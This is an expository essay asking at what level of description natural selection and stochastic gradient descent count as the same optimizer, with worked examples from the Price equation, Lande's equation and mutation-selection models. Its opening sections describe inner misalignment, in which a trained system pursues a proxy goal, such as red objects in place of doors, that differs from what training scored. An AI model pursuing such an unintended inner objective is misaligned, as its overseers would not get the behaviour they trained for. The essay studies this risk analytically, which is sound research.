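# Evolution and gradient descent: at what level of description they are the same optimizer

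## Two processes that improve by small steps, and four ways to describe them

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Engineers train most modern neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant, which changes a network's adjustable numbers in small steps that lower its error. The two processes look broadly similar. Each starts with something that works badly, changes it slightly many times without foresight, and ends with something that works well.

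The likeness matters to people who worry about AI because of how humans evolved. Over many thousands of generations, natural selection favoured human lineages that left more descendants, yet the humans who resulted want food, company, sex and status, and many use contraception. If gradient descent is the same as natural selection in the relevant respect, a network trained on one score may also end up pursuing something else. Otherwise, the human case gives no reason to expect this of networks.

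### Natural selection

One of Darwin's examples was a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster and catch more prey, and their pups tend to inherit the long legs, so long legs become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes these conditions and then criticizes them at length.

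Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs, that long-legged wolves leave three surviving pups each and short-legged wolves two, and that pups match their parents exactly. Ten wolves then leave 21 pups, of which three have long legs, so the share of long-legged wolves rises from 10 to about 14 percent. A generation later it reaches 20 percent. The proportions change without any individual wolf's legs getting longer. Three and two are the absolute fitnesses, the expected number of descendants. Dividing them by the population average of 2.1 gives relative fitnesses of about 1.43 and 0.95. A variant's new share is its old share times its relative fitness.

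Mutation, recombination and drift work alongside selection. Mutation, an error in copying genes, supplies new variants whether or not they help. Recombination shuffles the genes of two parents, so variants from separate lineages can meet in one offspring. Drift is change by luck, as when the long-legged wolf drowns before it breeds. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes drift from selection by whether the trait itself caused the difference in reproduction.

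### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula. Its output depends on its input and on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. The loss is the number that training lowers, a measure of how far the outputs fall short of the targets; where training aims to raise a score instead, such as a reward, the loss is the negative of that score. At each step the training program draws a small random batch of examples, a minibatch, and works out the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. The list of those slopes is the gradient. Then it moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

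θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the minibatch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step.

A toy network with two parameters, a and b, outputs ax + b, and its loss is the average squared error. It starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and the first batch drawn has two examples, x = 1 with target 3 and x = 2 with target 5. The outputs are 1 and 2, the errors are −2 and −3, and the loss is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The slope for a is the average of 2 × error × x, or −8, and the slope for b is the average of 2 × error, or −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves a to 1.8 and b to 0.5. The outputs are now 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss has fallen to 0.65. A batch with only the second example would have given slopes of −12 and −6 and so a different step, and the method is called stochastic because each step depends on which examples happen to be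 drawn.

Two slopes are easy to find by hand. But a large network has billions of parameters, and nudging each one to measure its effect on the loss would take billions of runs. Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter in a single backward pass. It applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting from the output, and reuses at each layer the results from the layer after it. Backpropagation only computes the slopes, which SGD then turns into a step.

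### Goals inside the thing that was shaped

Much of the vocabulary for the worry about goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The outer optimizer ("base optimizer" in the paper) is the process that shapes a system, which is natural selection for organisms and training for networks. An inner objective ("mesa-objective" in the paper) is a goal that the shaped system itself pursues.

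Many things produced by a search have no objective of their own. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Most organisms, including plants, fail this strict test, and we can't tell from a network's behaviour alone whether it passes.

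Inner misalignment is a difference between the inner objective and what the outer optimizer scored. It is distinct from the older worry that the score fails to capture what the makers wanted, since it could occur even if they had chosen the score perfectly. It usually arises through a proxy, something that accompanied a high score during shaping but may not do so later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn exactly the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, they would go to different places. Sex and food are proxies of this kind for humans, though Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

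### Why "the same" needs a level

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, held that explaining any system that processes information means answering different questions at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes his example of a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why: addition, with its rules about zero and the order of the numbers. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the notation, such as adding the last digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the wires and transistors. A child adding with a pencil can use the same algorithm as the register without any of its hardware.

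*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains the same levels using the task of sorting a list of names. Sorting is a good example of what similarity at one level implies about the others. Bubble sort goes through a list, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two. If both programs start with the list 4, 1, 3, 2, bubble sort has 1, 3, 2, 4 after one pass, while mergesort has 1, 4 and 2, 3 after sorting its halves. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4.

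At the computational level the two programs are the same, and someone who knows only what they compute can predict the final list, but not the list halfway through or how long the job takes. For a thousand names in reverse order, bubble sort makes about a million comparisons and mergesort fewer than ten thousand. Two programs can also use the same procedure but differ at the computational level, as when one mergesort puts numbers in rising order and another in falling order.

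Even "the same algorithm" has no fixed meaning. Yanofsky (2017), in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist*, describes a mergesort by Alice and another by Bob as two programs for one algorithm, but concedes that judging when programs are "essentially the same" is partly subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition could capture the ordinary notion. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while the modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Starting from 100 and 7, the modern version reaches 2 in one step and Euclid's takes fourteen. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. A programmer who cares about running time has reason to call them different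 algorithms, though the difference disappears on a machine so simple that it divides by repeated subtraction.

Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what one wants them for. Likewise, whether natural selection and SGD are the same optimizer depends on the level of description and on what one wants to predict. Here the prediction concerns the goals of trained networks, and it is not obvious in advance which similarities are relevant to it.

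Marr's three levels do not quite fit this case, but their number is not fixed. Marr counted four in *Visual Information Processing*, and Chandaria and colleagues use five, on the ground that levels belong wherever the theories under discussion divide. The levels can also be applied to either the training process or the finished network. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) brought them to machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that they took the algorithm to be the learning algorithm that trains a network. Finding the algorithm that the finished network runs requires interpreting the network's insides. Because a comparison of SGD with natural selection is about the training process, it needs a further argument to support a claim about the finished network's inner objectives.

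### Four descriptions

The writers who compare natural selection with SGD divide over four descriptions, and much of their disagreement comes from moving between them.

In the *coarse description*, a process makes repeated small changes that tend to raise a score. SGD fits this description, and so does natural selection, with the qualification that the score can change as the population changes. For example, when each of two types does better when it is rare, the population settles at a mixture and stops improving. The description also fits many other processes. In a comment on CuriousApe11's LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), faul_sname proposed the bacterium *E. coli* as a better biological match for gradient descent. The bacterium swims straight for longer when food is increasing and otherwise tumbles into a new random direction, so it drifts toward the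 food. This process changes the bacterium's position, and a position cannot acquire goals, however well the process works. An argument that uses the coarse description to conclude that a process produces inner objectives therefore needs a further premise about the thing being changed.

The *law of change* is the equation for the average change in one step. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one equation for both processes:

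Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

The bar marks an average over a population, though the equation also covers a single set of parameters. The force f pushes toward better performance, the matrix M rescales that push in different directions, b collects momentum and other biases, and ξ is noise. Frank derives the equation from the Price equation, a way of splitting up the change in an average, and presents it as a mathematical structure, not a hypothesis that data could refute. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes a similar claim about Lande's equation, an older one from evolutionary genetics, calling it "literally gradient ascent".

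Two processes can follow the same law and still produce each step differently. The *update procedure* is how a process finds changes and selects which to make or keep. SGD computes the slopes, adjusts its one network, and moves on to the next batch. No rival versions compete, and the basic method doesn't check whether the step helped. Natural selection doesn't compute slopes. Mutation and recombination produce variants, which survive or die, and the number of descendants each leaves determines which remain.

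The *search space* is what the adjustable quantities encode. Hubinger and colleagues note that SGD sets a network's weights directly, whereas natural selection acts on DNA, which produces the structure of a brain only indirectly. Much of what an adult animal can do comes from within-lifetime learning, which changes its brain but is not recorded in its genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a single generation learns over many billions of steps, and that all of this learning is lost when the generation dies. CuriousApe11 had asked about this, and suggested that gradient descent might correspond to the learning rule inside a brain rather than to the selection that produced the rule.

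The coarse description, the law of change and the update procedure describe a step in increasing detail. The search space is the space in which the step is taken, so it is not simply a finer level than the other three. *Marr's three levels* argues that Marr's word "level" conflated how fine-grained a description is with what function a part has in its context. Evolution strategies show that the procedure and the search space can vary independently. They train a network by trying random changes to its weights and moving toward those that scored better, without computing derivatives. This procedure is closer to natural selection, but the search space is still that of SGD.

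Frank and others who find one equation in both processes base their argument on the law of change. Other writers start with mutation and selection and argue that, under simplifying assumptions, these amount to noisy gradient steps. People who expect training to produce unintended goals often think the coarse likeness is enough to support that prediction. Pope and Steven Byrnes think the search space matters most. Byrnes told CuriousApe11 that evolution is mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm. Others deny that gradient descent is a form of selection, or think it is closer to dog breeding.

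## The case that both obey one law of change

Frank, an evolutionary biologist, builds his law of change on an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, argues in *Direct From Darwin* that SGD with the right kind of noise is literally a simulation of evolution.

### The Price equation

Suppose that a population contains several types. Type i has share qᵢ, trait value θᵢ and relative fitness wᵢ, so its share in the next generation is qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ. Its offspring may differ from it, by Δθᵢ on average. Subtracting the old mean from the new one gives

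Δθ̄ = Σ qᵢ′(θᵢ + Δθᵢ) − Σ qᵢθᵢ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δθᵢ

Since qᵢ′ − qᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − 1) and relative fitness averages 1, the sum over changing shares is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with higher values tend to be fitter. The sum over offspring differences is the average of w times Δθ. This is the Price equation:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

*Price's equation made clear* attributes the covariance term to selection and the remaining term to transmission, which matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents.

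If the one long-legged wolf in the earlier example has legs of 80 centimetres and the nine others have legs of 70, the mean is 71. The long-legged wolf has a relative fitness of 1.43 and the others 0.95, so the covariance between fitness and leg length is 0.43. If pups match their parents, the mean rises to 71.43. If the long-legged wolf's pups grow legs 2 centimetres shorter than hers, the transmission term is −0.29 and the mean rises only to 71.14.

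The equation follows from the definitions of a share and a mean, so no observation, of wolves or anything else, could contradict it.

### From a covariance to a gradient

The next step is to fit a straight line to fitness by least squares:

wᵢ = 1 + f(θᵢ − θ̄) + ζᵢ

Least squares makes the covariance of the leftover ζ with θ zero, so Cov(w, θ) = f Var(θ) whether or not the true relation is a straight line. Among the wolves, the variance of leg length is 9 and the slope f is about 0.048 per centimetre, and their product is again 0.43.

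With several traits, the product becomes Mf. The matrix M contains the traits' variances and covariances. Each entry of f is the slope of relative fitness on one trait, with the other traits held constant. Biologists call f the selection gradient.

Russell Lande, an evolutionary biologist, published the best-known equation of this form in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the trait means, W̄ is the population's mean absolute fitness, and G is a covariance matrix that counts only the variation offspring inherit. This equation goes beyond the Price equation because it assumes that the traits have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Under that assumption, the regression slopes in f equal the slopes of log mean fitness with respect to the trait means. The population then climbs a real gradient, that of mean fitness, which is individual fitness averaged over the population's spread of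 trait values.

Suppose that longer legs help a wolf leave more pups, and that tail length makes no difference among wolves with equal legs. Measure both traits in standard deviations, and let

G = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], with selection gradient (0.2, 0)

Legs respond by 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, and tails by 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would change legs by 0.2 and leave tails unchanged.

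When wolves with long legs leave more pups and also tend to carry genes for long tails, tails lengthen too. Biologists call this a correlated response. A plain gradient step updates a single set of parameter values, not a population in which two parameters could be correlated, so each parameter responds only to its own slope.

The correlation can even move a trait in the direction selection opposes. If long tails are a slight handicap and the selection gradient is (0.2, −0.05), the response is (0.175, 0.05), so tails get longer, whereas a plain gradient step would shorten them. A trait with no inherited variation, and so no covariance with any other trait, would not change at all, however steep the gradient.

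An engineer could reproduce the wolves' response by multiplying the gradient by G before each step. Optimization researchers call such a matrix a preconditioner, and several popular training methods use one. This suggests that (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0) differ because the two processes use different matrices, and that the processes otherwise follow the same rule.

### Frank's law

Frank generalizes the rule to Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The bias b extends Price's transmission term to any systematic change that the force f doesn't cause. He adds the noise ξ, which averages to zero, as a separate term at the end of the derivation.

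The Price equation describes a population, whereas SGD updates a single parameter vector. Frank connects the two by observing that the change in the mean depends on the population only through M, f, b and ξ. So two populations with the same values for these will have the same change in mean, and a single vector will change by the same amount if it gets those values from another source.

He adds that regression slopes approach ordinary gradients as the trait values in a population get closer together. Suppose half of a population has trait value 1 + d, half has 1 − d, and absolute fitness is the cube of the trait value. The regression line then has slope 3 + d². This slope is 4 when d = 1 and 3.01 when d = 0.1, and it approaches 3, the slope of the fitness curve at 1, as d shrinks.

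But the variance has also shrunk, from 1 to 0.01, and if it reaches zero the population no longer responds to selection. So M can't remain a covariance once the population has become a single point. It can instead come from the curvature of the loss or from a learning rate that an engineer picks. Frank treats this as a change of interpretation, since a covariance matrix is one way to rescale a space and an algorithm may use another. In his account, natural processes set M in a living population, while the designer of an algorithm chooses it.

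The methods he places under the law include Newton's method, momentum and Adam. Newton's method divides slopes by the local curvature, so it takes shorter steps where the slope changes quickly. Suppose the performance is −(x² + 100y²)/2 and the current point is (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −100). A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 goes to (0, −99), far past the peak at (0, 0), while Newton's method lands exactly on the peak. Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, keeps a running average of past gradients, which works as momentum, and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients.

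Bayesian updating revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times its relative likelihood, just as a type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness. Suppose an urn has a 10 percent chance of holding 30 percent red balls, and otherwise holds 20 percent. Drawing a red ball raises the chance that it is the 30 percent urn to 14 percent. If the ball is put back and a second draw is also red, the chance rises to 20 percent. The shares of long-legged wolves in successive generations were the same three numbers, calculated the same way.

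| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Slopes of relative fitness on the traits | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Drift |
| SGD | Learning rate, the same in every direction | Gradient of the negative loss | None | Error from sampling a minibatch |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the local curvature | Gradient of performance | None | None |
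| Adam | Learning rate divided by typical gradient size, for each parameter | Current gradient | Momentum from past gradients | Error from sampling a minibatch |
| Bayesian updating | Covariance of the parameters under the old probabilities | Slopes of relative likelihood on the parameters | None | None |

### Lineages that take noisy gradient steps

Grimmer avoids replacing the covariance with something else. He keeps a real population with real variation, and looks for SGD inside it.

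His population is asexual. Each individual's genotype is a list of numbers, which its offspring inherit with small random mutations of variance μ² in every direction. Fitness is a score that the modeller fixes for each genotype in each environment. It represents survival and number of offspring, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the population. Under these assumptions, dividing the population into groups, following each group's descendants as a separate lineage, and putting the lineages back together later gives exactly the same result as following the whole population, provided that each lineage's weight is multiplied every generation by a factor proportional to its mean fitness. If two lineages start out equal in size and have mean fitnesses of 2 and 1, the fitter one is eight times as large after three generations.

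Now take one lineage whose genotypes have a normal distribution with mean φ and covariance V, and suppose that V is small compared with the scale on which fitness curves. After a generation of selection and mutation, to a good approximation,

φ becomes φ + V ∇ log F, and V becomes V + μ²I

where F is the fitness score and I is the identity matrix. The mean takes a gradient step, and the lineage's own variation serves as the learning rate. A lineage that starts with one individual has no variation, so selection doesn't shift its mean in the first generation. By then mutation has given it a variance of μ², and a generation later 2μ². The lineage speeds up until it is too wide for the approximation to hold.

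To keep the lineage narrow, the modeller goes on following only a part of it. Suppose that heights in a large crowd have a variance of 10, and that someone sorts the crowd into groups, each with a normal distribution of variance 6. The group means then have a variance of 4, which is the variation that the groups lost. Picking a group at random therefore shifts the mean by a random amount. Since mutation adds μ²I in each generation, the covariance W of that shift is

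W = μ²I − (V_next − V_now)

If μ² is 0.01 and the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the noise must have variance 0.02. If the rate stays constant, the variance must be 0.01. If the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the variance must be zero. The rate cannot rise faster than this, because the variance would have to be negative.

In a single lineage, these random shifts are genetic drift, but the population as a whole changes without any randomness. Grimmer uses this to reconcile Ronald Fisher, who stressed steady selection in large populations, with Sewall Wright, who gave drift in small groups a major role. In a maze whose corridors are all equally fit, for example, mutation spreads the whole population along the corridors until it reaches the exit at a predictable time. A single narrow lineage has no gradient to follow in the maze, so it finds the exit only by chance.

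Such a lineage becomes SGD if we treat the variance as the learning rate, log F as the negative loss, and the change of environment between generations as the change of minibatch. A run of SGD whose noise obeys the relation for W is then the history of one possible lineage, and a properly weighted ensemble of such runs would reconstruct the entire population. This is why Grimmer calls the algorithm a faithful simulation of evolution. The loss must also be close to quadratic across the width of the lineage, and the step must be small relative to the curvature. The learning rate must not depend on the gradient at the current point, because the modeller chooses the size of the groups before knowing which one will be drawn.

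Ordinary SGD includes no such noise, and minibatch sampling doesn't supply it, because the minibatch corresponds to the environment in this translation. Without added noise and at a constant learning rate, the relation holds only if the mutation rate is zero. Near a fitness peak, selection would then gradually use up the population's variation, with no mutation to replace it. The result therefore applies to a modified SGD, although the modification is small and the range of methods covered is wide. Others have derived noisy gradient steps from mutation and selection by assuming very small mutations, but their learning rate is constant and the same in all directions. Grimmer's lineages can have a changing learning rate and can vary more in some directions than in others.

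Adam needs more modification, because its momentum keeps the parameters moving even where the current gradient is zero. Where fitness is flat, selection doesn't push a population's mean in any particular direction, so the mean can only drift. Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance along the direction of past progress, which strengthens selection in that direction. The step has Adam's usual momentum if the current gradient equals the average of past ones, but momentum has no effect if the two are at right angles, as the algorithm measures them. The typical gradient size must also be computed from earlier steps only, and the noise must obey the relation.

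He tried the altered Adam on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two parameters and a narrow, curving ridge. Noisy gradient ascent had to take such small steps that it mostly wandered at random, while both the original and altered Adam passed the test. The repair evidently doesn't severely impair Adam on this problem, but a two-parameter test is weak evidence about networks with billions of parameters.

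### How much the common form explains

Adam fits Frank's law as it stands, but it isn't evolution by Grimmer's standard, so fitting the law doesn't make a process a kind of natural selection. Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use it to label an optimizer's parts, but not to find out what landscape or mode of reproduction would produce that optimizer, or whether any could. Frank concedes much of this at the end of his derivation, where he calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

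The form is very permissive. Frank's M is positive definite, so multiplying a gradient by M may turn it, but always by less than a right angle. For any single uphill step, some positive-definite M turns the gradient into exactly that step. If M can be any such matrix, calling a step Mf adds nothing to the coarse description, in which the process makes small changes that tend to raise a score. Because of the bias term, even a program that shrank every weight by one percent at each step, whatever the loss, would fit the law with f set to zero, though it wouldn't be improving anything.

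In Bayesian updating, the probabilities of the hypotheses about the urn change exactly as the wolves' shares do, and no hypothesis gains a goal as a result. A common law of change therefore gives no reason by itself to expect inner objectives in a trained network, and neither does the coarse description.

The law also can't forecast later changes on its own. In the wolf example, mean leg length rises by 0.43 centimetres in one generation and by 0.57 in the next. The second rise is larger because the variance grows from 9 to about 12. The Price equation fits both changes, but the covariance in one generation doesn't determine the covariance in the next. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* discusses this limitation, known as dynamical insufficiency, with the example of songs that influence later songs. To forecast the wolves' leg length, we must also assume that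 pups match their parents and that each type keeps leaving the same number of pups.

Other critics object to the regression. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* argues that users of the Price equation fit straight lines to relations that may be curved, and that the coefficients mean nothing if the model is wrong. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* makes a related point by writing a different Price-like equation for each model of social behaviour. Suppose that a helpful trait lowers its bearer's fitness by one unit and raises its partner's by three, and that regressing partners' traits on animals' own traits gives a slope of 0.5. Regressing fitness on an animal's own trait alone then gives a slope of −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. If the regression also includes the partner's trait, the slope on the animal's own trait is −1. Both regressions give the correct change in the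 mean, but only the second shows that the trait harms its bearer. So f may not show what causes success even when Mf is exactly right.

In a 1973 letter cited in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't separate selection pressure from properties of the population. Splitting the covariance into M for the population and f for the pressure only partly solves this problem, because f still depends on the population. In the example with the cube, f was 4 for the wide population and 3.01 for the narrow one, although the fitness curve was the same.

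Defenders of the Price equation reply that it was never meant as a prediction. *Price's equation made clear* accepts that it is a mathematical identity, but argues that critics who call it useless misunderstand how biologists use it, which is to add assumptions and derive results. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* calls the equation "model-generating" for this reason, and lists among the results the breeder's equation, which predicts how far a trait will respond to selection. Lande's equation also has content beyond the identity, because it rests on a claim about how traits vary.

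Frank also offers an explanation of why Mf appears in so many fields. Suppose a process takes the small step Δ that maximizes its gain minus a penalty for the distance moved. If the gain is f·Δ and the penalty is ½Δ·M⁻¹Δ, the best step is exactly Mf. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to set the penalty, while in a population the penalty is high in directions with little variation. This shared form allows researchers to apply results from one field to another. Frank suggests that methods for estimating curvature may help explain how populations evolve, and that engineers may learn from selection acting on several levels at once, such as individuals and groups.

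The same answer applies to Bayesian updating. According to *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, Frank had earlier dismissed Bayesian accounts of natural selection because they seemed to add little to the existing mathematics. The article argues that the correspondence links evolutionary theory to established results in statistics and control theory. For example, it matches Fisher's theorem on the rate at which selection increases fitness with a known result about the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In *The Price Equation Program* (2018), Frank later argued that selection, Bayesian updating and mechanics share a structure.

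This defence succeeds for theorems about the size and direction of a step, which hold wherever their assumptions do, whether the thing that changes is a wolf population, a network or a set of probabilities. But these theorems take M and f as given, so they don't cover how a process obtains them, including how many trials it takes to estimate a gradient without computing one. Predictions also depend on the particular values. We can predict that the wolves' tails will lengthen if we know G and the selection gradient, but not from Frank's law alone.

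## The case that mutation and selection amount to noisy gradient steps

If natural selection follows a gradient without computing one, it must do so because some random variants survive and others don't. Frank's law doesn't describe this process, and Grimmer's lineages already contain a spread of variants. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, instead started with a single parent and a single mutant, and argued on LessWrong that under certain assumptions their descendants perform SGD. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that the process resembles SGD but is far from equivalent to it.

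### One parent and one mutant

In Sourbut's model, a parent splits in two. One offspring is a perfect copy, the other has a small mutation, and only one of them survives to split again. The genome is a list of numbers θ, and the mutation adds a random list ε to it. Each genome has a fixed score S(θ), which Sourbut calls fitness, although it isn't an expected number of descendants. The mutant's chance of surviving rises with its advantage over the copy, S(θ + ε) − S(θ).

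Sourbut assumes that mutations of a given size are equally likely in every direction. If they are also very small, a mutation's advantage depends only on how far uphill it goes. Two mutations that go equally far uphill but veer to opposite sides therefore have the same chance of surviving, and on average their sideways movements cancel. A mutation that goes uphill survives more often than its mirror image going downhill, so the average change points straight up the gradient.

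Its length depends on the survival rule. A common choice is the logistic rule, in which a mutant with advantage ΔS survives with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔS))

where β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a mutant that scores 1 more than the copy survives 73 percent of the time, and one with an equal score survives half the time. For small mutations, ΔS is close to ε·∇S and p is close to ½ + (β/4)ΔS. The genome changes by ε if the mutant survives and by nothing otherwise, so the average change is

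E(pε) ≈ ½E(ε) + (β/4)E[ε(ε·∇S)] = (β/4)σ²∇S

The term ½E(ε) is zero because mutations have no preferred direction. The other term becomes a gradient step with a learning rate of βσ²/4, because each coordinate of the mutation has variance σ² and is uncorrelated with the rest.

Suppose the genome is one number, the score rises by 2 for each unit of it, mutations are +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and β = 1. The uphill mutant survives 55 percent of the time and the downhill mutant 45 percent. The average change per contest is 0.005, which agrees with the formula. But in any one contest the genome moves by 0.1 or not at all, so the typical movement is about 0.07, or about fourteen times the average. The average uphill movement takes about 200 contests to add up to as much as the accumulated noise.

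Sourbut counts a step only when a mutant wins. This happens in about half of the contests, so his average step is about twice as long as the average over all contests and has the same direction.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Sourbut lists six assumptions: the score is fixed, the genome is a constant-length list of continuous numbers, mutations are equally likely in all directions, mutations are infinitesimally small, the population never exceeds two, and no genes pass between lineages. He thinks none of these is wholly true of real organisms.

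The fixed score rules out populations in which a type does better when it is rare, as males do. Sourbut compares such populations to networks that engineers train by having them play against each other and copying the more successful ones. He suggests that natural selection resembles SGD over short periods and this kind of training over long ones.

Real genomes are also strings of letters. DNA has nothing halfway between an A and a G, so a genome has neighbours with higher or lower scores but no slope.

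If mutations are larger or more frequent in some directions than in others, the average step no longer follows the gradient. A coordinate whose mutations have four times the variance of another's moves four times as far on an equal slope, much as inherited variation rescales the response in Lande's equation. Mutations that tend to go one way can reverse the average step. If six mutations in ten go downhill in the one-number example, the average change becomes −0.005, and the genome gets steadily worse even though selection favours the better mutants. Sourbut calls this case biased SGD.

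When mutations are noticeably large, selection responds to the difference in score between two points, which may not reflect the slope at either. The learning rate also depends on the size of the mutations and the strength of selection, whereas an engineer running SGD can set it separately.

The derivation also works for a larger population if mutations are so rare that each one has either spread to everyone or vanished before the next arises. The chance of spreading to everyone then replaces the chance of beating one copy. The derivation fails if several mutations are spreading at once in an asexual population, because two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals can't end up in the same genome. One lineage must displace the other, or the two must coexist.

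Recombination removes this obstacle, and Sourbut uses it to build his most realistic model. He divides the genome into a part that everyone shares and a set of mutations still "in flight". Genes eventually mix through the whole population, so each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. Each mutation that spreads is, on average, a small step up the gradient, and so is the sum of all those that spread over a given period.

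This model still needs a fixed score and tiny mutations, since otherwise the value of one mutation could depend on which others are spreading at the same time. Suppose the score is a + b + 10ab and separate mutations raise a and b from zero. If each mutation adds 0.1, a third of their joint gain comes from the interaction term, 10ab. If each adds 0.001, only about half a percent does. Universal mixing also means the population can never split into species.

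### Mutating the weights of a network

The same argument applies to a neural network, with its weights in place of the genome. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that adds a normally distributed random number of variance σ² to every weight. The procedure keeps every change that doesn't raise the loss L, and keeps a change that raises it by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL). With β = 1000, for example, a change that raises the loss by 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of being kept.

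For small mutations, the average change per trial is −(βσ²/2)∇L, with random noise of variance σ² in each weight. The learning rate is twice that of the logistic rule because this procedure keeps nearly all very small changes and the logistic rule keeps about half.

Smaller mutations make the formula more accurate, but they don't make a single run smoother. Halving σ cuts both the average movement and the variance of the noise to a quarter, so the same progress takes four times as many trials and accumulates as much noise as before. Stronger selection, meaning a higher β, reduces that noise.

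If β is infinite, the procedure keeps only changes that don't raise the loss. The average change then becomes

−(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

Dividing by |∇L|, the length of the gradient, leaves only its direction, so the average step is about 0.4σ long however steep the slope is. Smaller mutations do make a run smoother here, because halving σ halves the average step but quarters the variance of the noise in each step. The run then needs twice as many steps to make the same progress, and accumulates half as much variance.

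Whitelam and colleagues tested the infinite case on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. They started 1,000 runs from the same weights and compared the average of those runs with a version of gradient descent whose step size also didn't depend on the gradient's length. The averages followed gradient descent closely, except for some discrepancy in the largest weights, and the gap shrank as the mutations got smaller. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs reached almost the same weights as gradient descent.

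In these tests each trial covered, on average, about a tenth of the distance of a gradient step. When the mutations in the deep network were a thousand times larger, evolution no longer matched gradient descent. Larger mutations can still train a network, but by a different path, and beyond some size learning becomes too slow to be practical.

With β = 1000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did resemble it. All these experiments used the full training set to compute the loss, so they compared mutation with plain gradient descent, not the minibatch method used for large networks.

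### Keeping the best of many mutants

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, did include minibatches. They began with a model from population genetics in which a well-adapted population meets a new environment and adapts by one mutation after another. The model requires strong selection (Ns far above 1) and rare mutation (Nμ below 1), where N is the population size, s is the typical advantage of a mutation and μ is the mutation rate at each site in the genome. For example, a population of 10,000 with an advantage of one percent and a mutation rate of one in a million has an Ns of 100 and an Nμ of 0.01.

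Under these conditions, each mutation succeeds or fails according to its own effect on fitness. Kucharavy and colleagues turned this into a search that tries N random changes to a network, measures each one separately, and keeps the best. They proved that as N goes to infinity and the maximum step length goes to zero, the chosen change converges to the step SGD would take on the same minibatch. The proof requires the loss to be smooth nearby and its gradient to be nonzero.

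Within a tiny distance of the current weights, the loss is almost linear, so the best reachable point lies straight downhill, and enough random tries will include one close to it. With two parameters, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of straight downhill, so 20 tries have a 97 percent chance of including at least one that close. Kucharavy and colleagues concede that getting this close is unrealistic with more than about 100 parameters.

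The theorem also fits the search better than it fits the population that inspired it. It assumes a process that compares a vast number of candidates at each step and keeps only the best, which doesn't happen in a population where mutations arrive and spread one at a time.

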